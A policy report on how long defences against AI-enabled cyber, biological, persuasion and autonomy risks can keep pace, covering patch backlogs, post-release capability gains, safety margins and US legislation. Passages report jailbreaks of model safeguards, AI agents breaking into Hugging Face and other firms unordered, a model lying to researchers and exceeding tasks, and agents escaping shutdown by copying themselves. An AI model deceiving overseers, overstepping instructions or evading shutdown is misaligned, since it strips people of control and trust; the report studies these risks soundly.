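Anthropic tried to use the buffer to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it offered Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations whose software many others depend on, without releasing the model to the public. It added about 150 more in June. Some important defenders got access later than others. CISA, the American cyber agency, received full access about two months after the first partners, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). NATO got access to OpenAI's best cyber models in November, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026).

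Finding flaws soon stopped being the difficult part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws publicly disclosed by 21 large software organisations in June, and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. Some of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws.

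Repairs have gone much more slowly than discovery. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) lists 5,087 flaws that the company had reported to open-source projects by 2 November. The volunteers and staff who maintain those projects had patched 629 of them (12%). Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in all, and outside security firms had checked 6,376. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

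In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That figure presumably covers only the 75 of 530 flaws that maintainers had fixed by then, so it leaves out the slow cases. The size of the backlog may be a better guide. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard about two months before the November count. Maintainers were patching roughly 100 flaws a month, and at that pace the remaining 4,458 would take more than three and a half years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers will decide that some flaws are not worth fixing and Anthropic may miss patches that nobody announces.

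Outsiders also question how serious the flaws are. Garrity, whose company sells data on software vulnerabilities, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for not releasing the details needed to check its claims (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). If the ratings are inflated, the unpatched flaws are less dangerous than they look, but maintainers still have to spend time working out which ones matter.

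A patch protects an organisation only after someone installs it. Verizon's annual study of breaches found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% a year earlier. The data predate the surge in AI-discovered flaws. The median organisation also had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with, as CIS's *Security Stagflation* notes, so carelessness is probably not the main explanation. Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied Verizon with data, describes defenders in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* as working harder and still falling behind.

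A typical flaw can be fixed well within a buffer of 4 to 7 months, because a patch takes two weeks to write and 43 days to install, or 57 days in total. By convention, researchers give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw. If the maker uses all 90, the total rises to 133 days, slightly too long for a four-month buffer. Thousands of flaws also arrive at once, and half of organisations take longer than the median of 43 days to install a patch.

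Patching also comes too late for the first victims of many attacks. Google's researchers found that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, but an estimated 7 days before it in 2025 (Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). Patches still limit the damage. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch came out, and three more exploited it afterwards, against organisations that could have installed the patch.

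Old equipment is harder still to protect. Operators of power grids and water systems often can't patch a machine without interrupting the service, so they have to restrict access to it instead. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of such systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Organisations had also fully patched barely half of the newly exploited flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as those that provide remote access, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*.

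### Screening, vaccines and stockpiles

Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and broad antiviral drugs, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for disease. She offers them as a sketch rather than expert advice.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA works before an attack. A supplier that screens compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and refuses suspicious customers. It can apply an updated list to the next order, so this defence can improve quickly. But a refused customer can try a supplier that doesn't screen, and closing that gap requires laws or agreements in many countries.

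Vaccines take much longer than software patches. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators began authorising vaccines that had passed large trials in December, about 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, yet about 24 times as long as the two weeks Anthropic gives for a software patch. AI might help design vaccines faster, but most of the 11 months went on testing and manufacturing.

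Governments can avoid some of this delay by buying stockpiles in advance. Stockpiled masks can reach hospitals in days, and they work against airborne pathogens that nobody predicted. Biological defence therefore depends more than cyber defence on work finished before an attack. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. AISI's lag measurements cover only cyber, so they can't be used to estimate when that buffer will end.

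### Labelling, provenance and education

Platforms can label AI content as soon as they can recognise it, but labels may have little effect. In the experiments on the 2024 US election, the chatbot changed people's opinions even though they knew it would try to persuade them. Labelling also requires campaigns to disclose AI use honestly or platforms to detect it reliably, and most of the AI ads that researchers found in the 2026 midterms had no label.

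Provenance systems attach a signed record to a file, showing who made it and how they edited it. They could help a broadcaster prove that a real video is real, which matters if voters are inclined to disbelieve everything. These systems offer little protection against a persuasive argument, since anyone can copy the text without the record, and an argument can mislead people even if they know where it came from.

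Public education is probably slower. Each year's school leavers make up about one-sixtieth of the adult population, so a course on recognising manipulation, taught in the last year of school, would reach about a sixth of adults after ten years. Courses for adults could spread faster. There is no agreed test of when a population has become hard enough to persuade, so it is difficult to say how long this defence takes to build.

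### Access limits and shutdown

Developers can quickly stop an agent that runs on their own computers. AISI took about an hour to end its affected test runs in July 2026, although it had taken three days to notice the problem. Developers can also restrict what an agent can reach, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. These limits make agents less useful, so developers will be under pressure to relax them.

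Shutdown fails once an agent is running on computers that no responder controls. This defence could work perfectly until an agent copies itself elsewhere, whereas the 20-point lead shrinks a little every year. People could still search for the copies, but they would need the cooperation of the computers' owners.

Toner says that her argument does not cover loss of control. People have long adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The open-weight lag also gives no protection against loss of control, because the system that escapes could be a developer's newest model, running in its own data centre.

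### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

On 27 August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter on cyber defence (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). The text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". It predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become much more common and sophisticated within months, but argued that AI was also giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. It asked every organisation to treat security as an emergency and governments to fund defences for essential services. More than 150 organisations had signed by the time TechInformed covered it. The letter set no deadlines or targets, so it is hard to judge whether the signatories have kept to it. Several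 of them also sell the tools it recommends.

Defenders may have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else does, and a single fix can protect every user. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. If developers check all new code this way before releasing it, attackers may eventually run short of flaws. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

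Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's NCSC, argues that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. According to Martin's account of his reasoning, an attack either works or fails, so an AI can keep trying until it gets a clear sign of success. Defenders often get no such sign, and they have to act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon concludes that organisations cannot yet rely on automated defence.

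The same agency has described frontier models as a chance for security teams to get ahead of threats. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* quotes its account of British government teams finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. This is compatible with Chismon's view, which mainly concerns what happens after a flaw is found. The slow progress on Anthropic's list supports him for now, but Mozilla's experience suggests that a well-staffed organisation repairing its own product can do far better. A former head of the NCSC told Computer Weekly that holding the balance would take "a sustained effort and smart policymaking over many years", which is longer than any buffer measured so far.

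The balance between attack and defence looks different outside cyber. A failed attempt sets a biological attacker back more than it does a hacker, but defenders may need months to respond to one successful attack. In persuasion, the advantage probably goes to whichever side reaches more people. In autonomy, a developer may use one AI to monitor another, but if the two had similar training, the monitor may share the faults it is supposed to catch.

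### Rich and poor organisations

Within cyber, what can be contained depends on who is defending. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that a "digital divide" would "almost certainly" grow between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that don't (Muncaster, 2025, *How CISOs Can Stay on the Right Side*). Suppose a large bank starts 30 points ahead of attackers and improves by 10 points a year, while a small water company starts 5 points ahead and doesn't improve. If attackers' capability rises by 14 points a year, the bank stays ahead for seven and a half years and the water company for about four months.

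The water company lacks access to good models, but it also needs people to check what the models find and make the repairs without cutting off the water. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June. Anthropic has since opened its strongest models to more vetted security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and began sending engineers to work on site with the defenders of critical infrastructure, which is much harder to expand than access to a model.

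Poorer organisations benefit when a supplier fixes widely used software and the update installs automatically. A repaired browser protects a village clinic as well as it protects a bank. Old industrial controls rarely receive automatic updates, and the organisations that run them often supply a whole town. A country's ability to contain attacks may therefore depend more on its weakest essential services than on its average level of security.

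## What models gain after release

Estimates of how long a defensive lead will last usually start from tests that developers and government institutes run around the time of a model's release. People often learn to get more out of a model after that, even if its parameters never change. Because of these gains, a capability threshold can be crossed earlier than the tests indicate.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some domain once it can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the best model manages two hours at release. If time horizons double every five months, the test suggests that AI will reach the threshold in ten months. But if better software and a larger computing budget later multiply the horizon by four, the model that people already have can reach it. More generally, if a gain multiplies the horizon by k, and horizons double every d months, then:

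dating error in months = d × log₂ k

In this example the error is ten months, so a warning interval that seemed to be 24 months would be 14, which is too short if safeguards take 18 months to build. The formula holds only if the threshold describes what a real attacker can do with no cap on tools or spending. If evaluators had set the threshold using the same restricted test, they would already have allowed for the gain.

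### Four ways to improve an existing model

A better scaffold, the software around a model, can let the model run code, search the web, keep notes and divide a job into parts. Users can also give the model more computing power for each task, so that it can reason for longer, check its work or start again. Evaluators measure this use of computing power in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

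Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task, changes a model's parameters. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model. People can also combine a model with other systems, such as a second model that checks its answers or a robot that carries out its experiments. The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 may be an example, since attackers combined older models with a free testing program.

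*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare such gains. It estimated how much more computing power would have been needed in training to get the same improvement. In one case, a small model produced 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a trained checker picked the best. This beat a model trained with 26 times as much computing power, so the gain was at least 26-fold.

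Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' experiments, and those researchers may have chosen tests that favored their methods. The exact figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since built some of the techniques into their models, including step-by-step reasoning, which users in 2023 often had to request.

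### Cyber tools and token budgets

UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and tools. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved software, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it had needed before, so the same number of tokens would allow nearly eight times as many attempts.

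Larger token budgets seem to add even more. Lyptus Research estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). Lyptus had capped attempts at two million tokens. When it raised the cap to ten million, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That fivefold increase in tokens added 1.8 doublings, which matches about ten months of progress in new models at Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months.

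The true gain may be smaller. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, states that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If the reruns were fresh attempts, the model got a second chance at those tasks without having to repeat its successes. A model with a 50% chance of completing a task would then appear to succeed 75% of the time, even without extra tokens. This bias would not arise if each rerun continued from where the failed attempt had stopped, because an attempt that succeeds within two million tokens also succeeds within ten million.

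The summary also lists the longest task at 6.8 hours, so a 10.5-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Sean Peters, the founder of Lyptus Research, wrote in its funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, that the tasks "would certainly be saturated at higher token budgets".

Separate tests support the general finding. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months. The 14-hour estimate is slightly longer than the longest task used to produce it.

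Attackers could easily afford such budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If that pattern continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%, at a cost of perhaps $130 per attempt. That would be expensive for an evaluator who has to run thousands of attempts, but not for a criminal with one valuable target.

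### Where extra computing helps

Extra tokens help more in some fields than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token budgets on five benchmarks above the highest levels that evaluators typically use. The table shows the average gain across six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Increase in budget | Gain in score (points) |
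|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

Software gains are small partly because evaluators already use large token budgets there. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software performance by about 25%. The medical result is much stronger evidence of a limit, since 625 times as many tokens added almost nothing. In cyber, all ten models that AISI tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

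AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. Results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. Repeated attempts added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Hackers often get such feedback immediately, while someone in a laboratory may wait days for it.

### Biology and the limits set by laboratory work

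Tools can speed up the parts of biology that people do on a computer, but more tokens cannot make cells grow faster. UK AISI found that models with web search and specialist software could do part of the design work for plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. This might shorten the work from weeks to days, although the models still struggled to complete a whole design.

People may also learn to use an existing model better. Many participants in the Active Site trial never showed the AI a picture. Yet in UK AISI's tests, some models were beating experts by mid-2025 at diagnosing laboratory problems from pictures. Novices who photographed their experiments might therefore have got more help from the same models.

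*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI further trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cyber before releasing the model. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High level in both domains. Compared with other open models of the time, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but did not advance it substantially.

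This is fairly strong evidence about fine-tuning in 2025, because OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers. But it could not cover tools that did not yet exist. The tests were also done on computers, so even a large gain would not have shown that more people could succeed in a laboratory.

### Training a model to persuade

Prompting and later training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. In the Science experiments, training after the initial stage raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting raised it by as much as 27%. For example, telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points to their effect.

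A developer relying on size alone would need nearly 30 times as much training compute to match the effect of that one instruction. Ratios like this can be misleading. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique can look very valuable on their measure simply because extra training compute does little for the task.

The absolute gains are only a few points, but they cost little to achieve. UK AISI found that small open models trained specifically to persuade could rival larger, more expensive ones. A persuasion campaign might therefore not have to wait for an open model to match the best closed models in general ability. If so, a lag of several months between open and closed models would give less protection against persuasion than against cyberattacks.

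### Better software for autonomous agents

Software engineering provides the best evidence for autonomy, because an agent that can complete long programming jobs without help has some of the skills it would need to keep itself running. UK AISI used the SWE-bench benchmark to compare the best available agents with the best models in a basic scaffold. In late 2024, when the difference was largest, better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the strongest new model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent.

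Better software also helped on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that an agent scaffold lengthened GPT-5's 50% horizon from 0.56 to 1.44 hours, and Grok 4 Fast's from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. The best horizons on these problems were doubling roughly every 75 days. At that pace, the scaffold's gain equalled a little over three months of progress for GPT-5 and about six months for Grok 4 Fast. These estimates are rough because they cover only two models and one kind of problem.

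An agent's tendency to overstep its instructions can also rise or fall after release. In AISI's simulation, clearer instructions nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside software projects. If a customer writes vaguer instructions than the developer tested, the agent could overstep more often. Larger budgets also give agents more time to go wrong. AISI's own agents caused trouble over three days in July 2026, which a one-hour test could not have revealed.

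### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

A model that plans well and corrects its own mistakes has less need of a scaffold, the software that helps a model do these things. UK AISI's latest results on SWE-bench fit this view, because the gap between the best agents and models in a basic scaffold had begun to close. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful in general. Designers may not yet have adapted their scaffolds to the newest models, or the benchmark may have become too easy, since a model that already succeeds 85% of the time can gain at most 15 percentage points from a better scaffold.

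AISI found that newer models benefited more from extra tokens than older ones did, which suggests that some gains from larger computing budgets are growing. For models from the past year, the cyber trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months. An evaluator who kept the smaller cap would then underestimate both the current level and the pace of progress, and the error in dating capabilities would grow with each generation.

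Newer models improved unevenly, doing worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Still, the objection is more convincing for scaffolds than for computing budgets, at least in cyber.

### How large should a safety margin be?

Evaluators can allow for later gains by requiring protection before a model reaches the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts, so the rule makes some allowance for a persistent attacker.

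If a model never completes a task within the test's token budget, lowering the pass mark does not help it pass. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's study were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so at the lower limit a model would have failed them whether the pass mark was 10% or 50%.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes OpenAI's High level in cyber as a conservative rating that early-warning results can trigger. GPT-5.3 Codex did well on Irregular's individual hacking tasks but completed none of its longer scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in biology but not in AI self-improvement, so the company already judges each domain separately.

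The size of the margin should also vary between domains. A margin of six months' progress would roughly cover the gains from better software on Project Euler, but would fall well short of the 10 to 13 months that larger token budgets appear to add in cyber. Months of general progress are a poor unit for persuasion, because a developer can gain more from targeted training than from a larger model. For autonomy, a margin based on an agent's skills would not allow for changes in its tendency to misbehave.

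Biology may need a wide margin even if the expected gains are small, because one successful attack could be intolerable. But wide margins delay access for scientists and for defenders who would use the models to find software flaws or develop vaccines.

A developer can accept a smaller margin for a hosted model if it retests the model when better tools appear and can restrict access quickly. An open-weight model needs a larger margin because its developer must account at release for every improvement people might make while copies remain in use.

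## Whether a warning in one domain brings safeguards in another

Developers and governments have little reason to adopt wide safety margins in a domain where nothing has visibly gone wrong, but a warning from another domain might give them a reason. Safeguard transfer means adopting protections in one domain because of a warning in another. For example, a company whose AI agents have broken into a server might respond by tightening its checks on questions about pathogens.

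Acting on a warning from another domain matters most where a domain's own warnings come late. Suppose a serious cyber incident happens in month 0, people first notice biological misuse in month 30, and containment in biology fails in month 32. If biological safeguards take 18 months to build, defenders who start right after the cyber incident finish 14 months before containment fails, while those who wait for the biological warning finish 16 months after.

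Protections can spread through technical tools, company rules or law. Engineers can reuse a tool without any public alarm. Crash investigations help make aircraft safer even though people already agree that aircraft should be safe, and a record of how an agent escaped a test could help engineers in the same way. How well a tool works in another domain depends on what it checks. A filter trained to detect questions about pathogens won't detect hacking, and neither it nor a hacking filter will detect an agent that breaks into a server while doing a harmless-looking job. A monitor of an agent's actions could detect both a criminal's attack and one that nobody requested.

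A company rule or law can add safeguards in several domains at once, because it can cover every use of a model. But a warning may change only people's opinions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which voters wanted the next US president to back an AI slowdown. Such opinions lead to a safeguard only when they cause someone to test, restrict or monitor AI differently.

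### When warnings lead to action

Some advocates of halting frontier AI development argue against waiting for a warning, because an effective one has to meet seven conditions. It must come early enough to act on, make a strong impression, happen too quickly for people to get used to it, and differ from what they expected. People must blame AI for it and respond by opposing further AI development rather than wanting more. A suitable policy must also be ready, with supporters in a position to promote it.

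The table applies the first six conditions to two events that people often imagine as warnings. It omits the seventh, which depends more on preparation than on the kind of event.

| Condition | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-run attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | Doubtful, as it could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | Probably, as AI-run attacks have already begun |
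| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it stops a service people rely on |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the damage or AI's part in it is unusually large |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Likely |
| Backlash | Unlikely, as AI would help with the medical response | Unlikely at first, as AI would help defenders |

Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little impression outside the security world. The 2021 ransom attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

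After a pandemic or a cyberattack, governments could use more AI for defence without limiting AI itself. After a pandemic, they would want faster vaccine design and better screening of DNA orders, and AI can help with both. After a cyberattack, they would want AI to find and repair security flaws before attackers found them.

Political scientists have studied why some disasters change policy and others don't. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams: problems that need attention, policies specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the streams come together, and it can close quickly. Specialists often have a policy first and wait for a problem to attach it to.

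Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined "focusing events", which are sudden, uncommon and harmful events that policymakers and the public learn about at the same time. Birkland found that such an event changes policy more where an organised group is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers formed such a group for earthquakes, but there was no equivalent group for hurricanes.

A focusing event often leads to rules about that kind of event alone. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress ended more than a decade of deadlock by passing an oil-pollution law in August 1990, but the law didn't cover dangerous cargo in general. Within a month of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US government ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. Broader rules came far more slowly. Congress took ten months to pass a reporting law for critical infrastructure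 as a whole, and more than three years later the responsible agency still hadn't finished the detailed rules.

### Defence or limits in 2026

Responses to criminal hacking in 2026 mostly fit the claim about defence. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and more than 150 organisations signed OpenAI's letter calling for stronger cyber defences. Neither step added much protection against biological misuse, though Anthropic also kept the model from the public, which did add some.

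In June, however, a cyber warning led to a limit on AI, though no attack had occurred. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes export controls that the US Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards to get it to identify software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The suspension also prevented anyone from using the models for biology, but that protection ended when the department lifted the controls later that month.

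The Hugging Face break-in was harder to use as an argument for more AI, because no criminal had ordered it. When a person attacks with AI, the natural reply is that defenders need better AI, but this is less convincing when the defenders' AI might attack on its own. The sponsors of new limits in late 2026 mainly cite agents that acted without orders, which suggests that the argument for defensive AI holds better for misuse than for autonomy.

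### Why biology is better protected

Safeguards built for biology had not spread far to other domains by late 2025. UK AISI, which tested models released up to October 2025, found clear progress against biological misuse but much less in other areas. Its experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested. For biological requests, this took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Getting help with other kinds of harm was often much easier.

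More capable models did not have reliably better safeguards. In data from a public competition to attack AI systems, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concluded that robustness depended mostly on how much effort a developer put into it. Advances in general ability may therefore increase dangerous skills in several domains at once without improving the safeguards in most of them.

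Safeguards are uneven across domains partly for technical reasons. Developers may design a monitoring model to recognise only one category of request. Harmful requests are also easier to block when few people have a good reason to make similar ones. Some scientists need to ask about dangerous pathogens, but far more programmers need help finding faults in software. A developer that made its cyber filter as strict as its biology filter could block many of the security workers it wants to help.

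Removing harmful material from training data may be easier to transfer between domains. UK AISI reported early evidence that this could stop a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, though it was unclear how well the method would work in practice. Moonshot later removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but this undid only a modest part of the model's gain in hacking ability. The timing doesn't establish that Moonshot took the idea from another domain.

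### How Anthropic and OpenAI extended their protections

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their stricter protections to biology first. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology.

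Cyber followed in 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic took its clearest step in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. The gap between the two domains was about seven months at OpenAI and ten to eleven months at Anthropic.

The warning in biology probably did little to bring about the cyber protections. OpenAI had written thresholds for both domains before it applied protections in either, and it applied each set after evidence about the model's skill in that domain. A model that is improving generally may cross two thresholds within a year even if its developer learns nothing from the first. Experience with filters and user checks in biology may still have helped OpenAI build the cyber protections faster.

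A better candidate came in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cyber and began monitoring all of its agentic use for risky actions. The same monitoring can catch an agent that oversteps its instructions, so a warning in cyber led to a safeguard for autonomy. But OpenAI had confirmed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in only 17 days earlier, and may have wanted the monitoring even without the cyber warning.

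Written policies do little to encourage developers to apply a warning in one domain to others. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Most policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A policy that only lists dangers in advance does not require staff to ask whether an incident in one category has lessons for another.

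OpenAI has sometimes been stricter than a capability threshold would require. In late September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned an October launch. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

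These are failures of alignment, and the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had no mature threshold for long-range autonomy. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, but weak evidence that a warning in one domain brings safeguards in another, because the summer's incidents also concerned autonomy. OpenAI might have shelved the model even without those incidents, since customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. A release delayed by a new biological test that was introduced because of the break-in would be much clearer evidence.

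### What the bills in Congress would cover

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI confirmed its part in the break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call.

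The sponsors cited the break-in, but it can't have inspired the bill. The posted draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI said its models were responsible (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). This is close to Kingdon's account, in which people attach a finished policy to a new problem. The incident may still have improved the bill's chances. On 6 August Lieu told CNBC that further hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

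The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, cited the speed of AI progress as the reason for it and did not point to a particular incident.

Attention did not quickly produce votes in Congress. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators had three competing approaches, including a ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for voting on any of them (Stanciuc,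 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

By early December, Congress had stronger proposals to consider. Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Distinctive feature | Reasons its sponsors have given |
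|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency shutdown orders | The Hugging Face break-in and later hacks by agents |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Rapid progress in AI (original version) |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Rogue agents and past failures to regulate technology companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies and binding standards | Models that escape tests and hack other companies |

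The sponsors' examples come mostly from autonomy and cyber. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, objected to letting developers regulate themselves when their AI has escaped from tests and broken into other firms' computers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote in September of researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He also recalled that Congress had failed to deal with social media and foreign interference online (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

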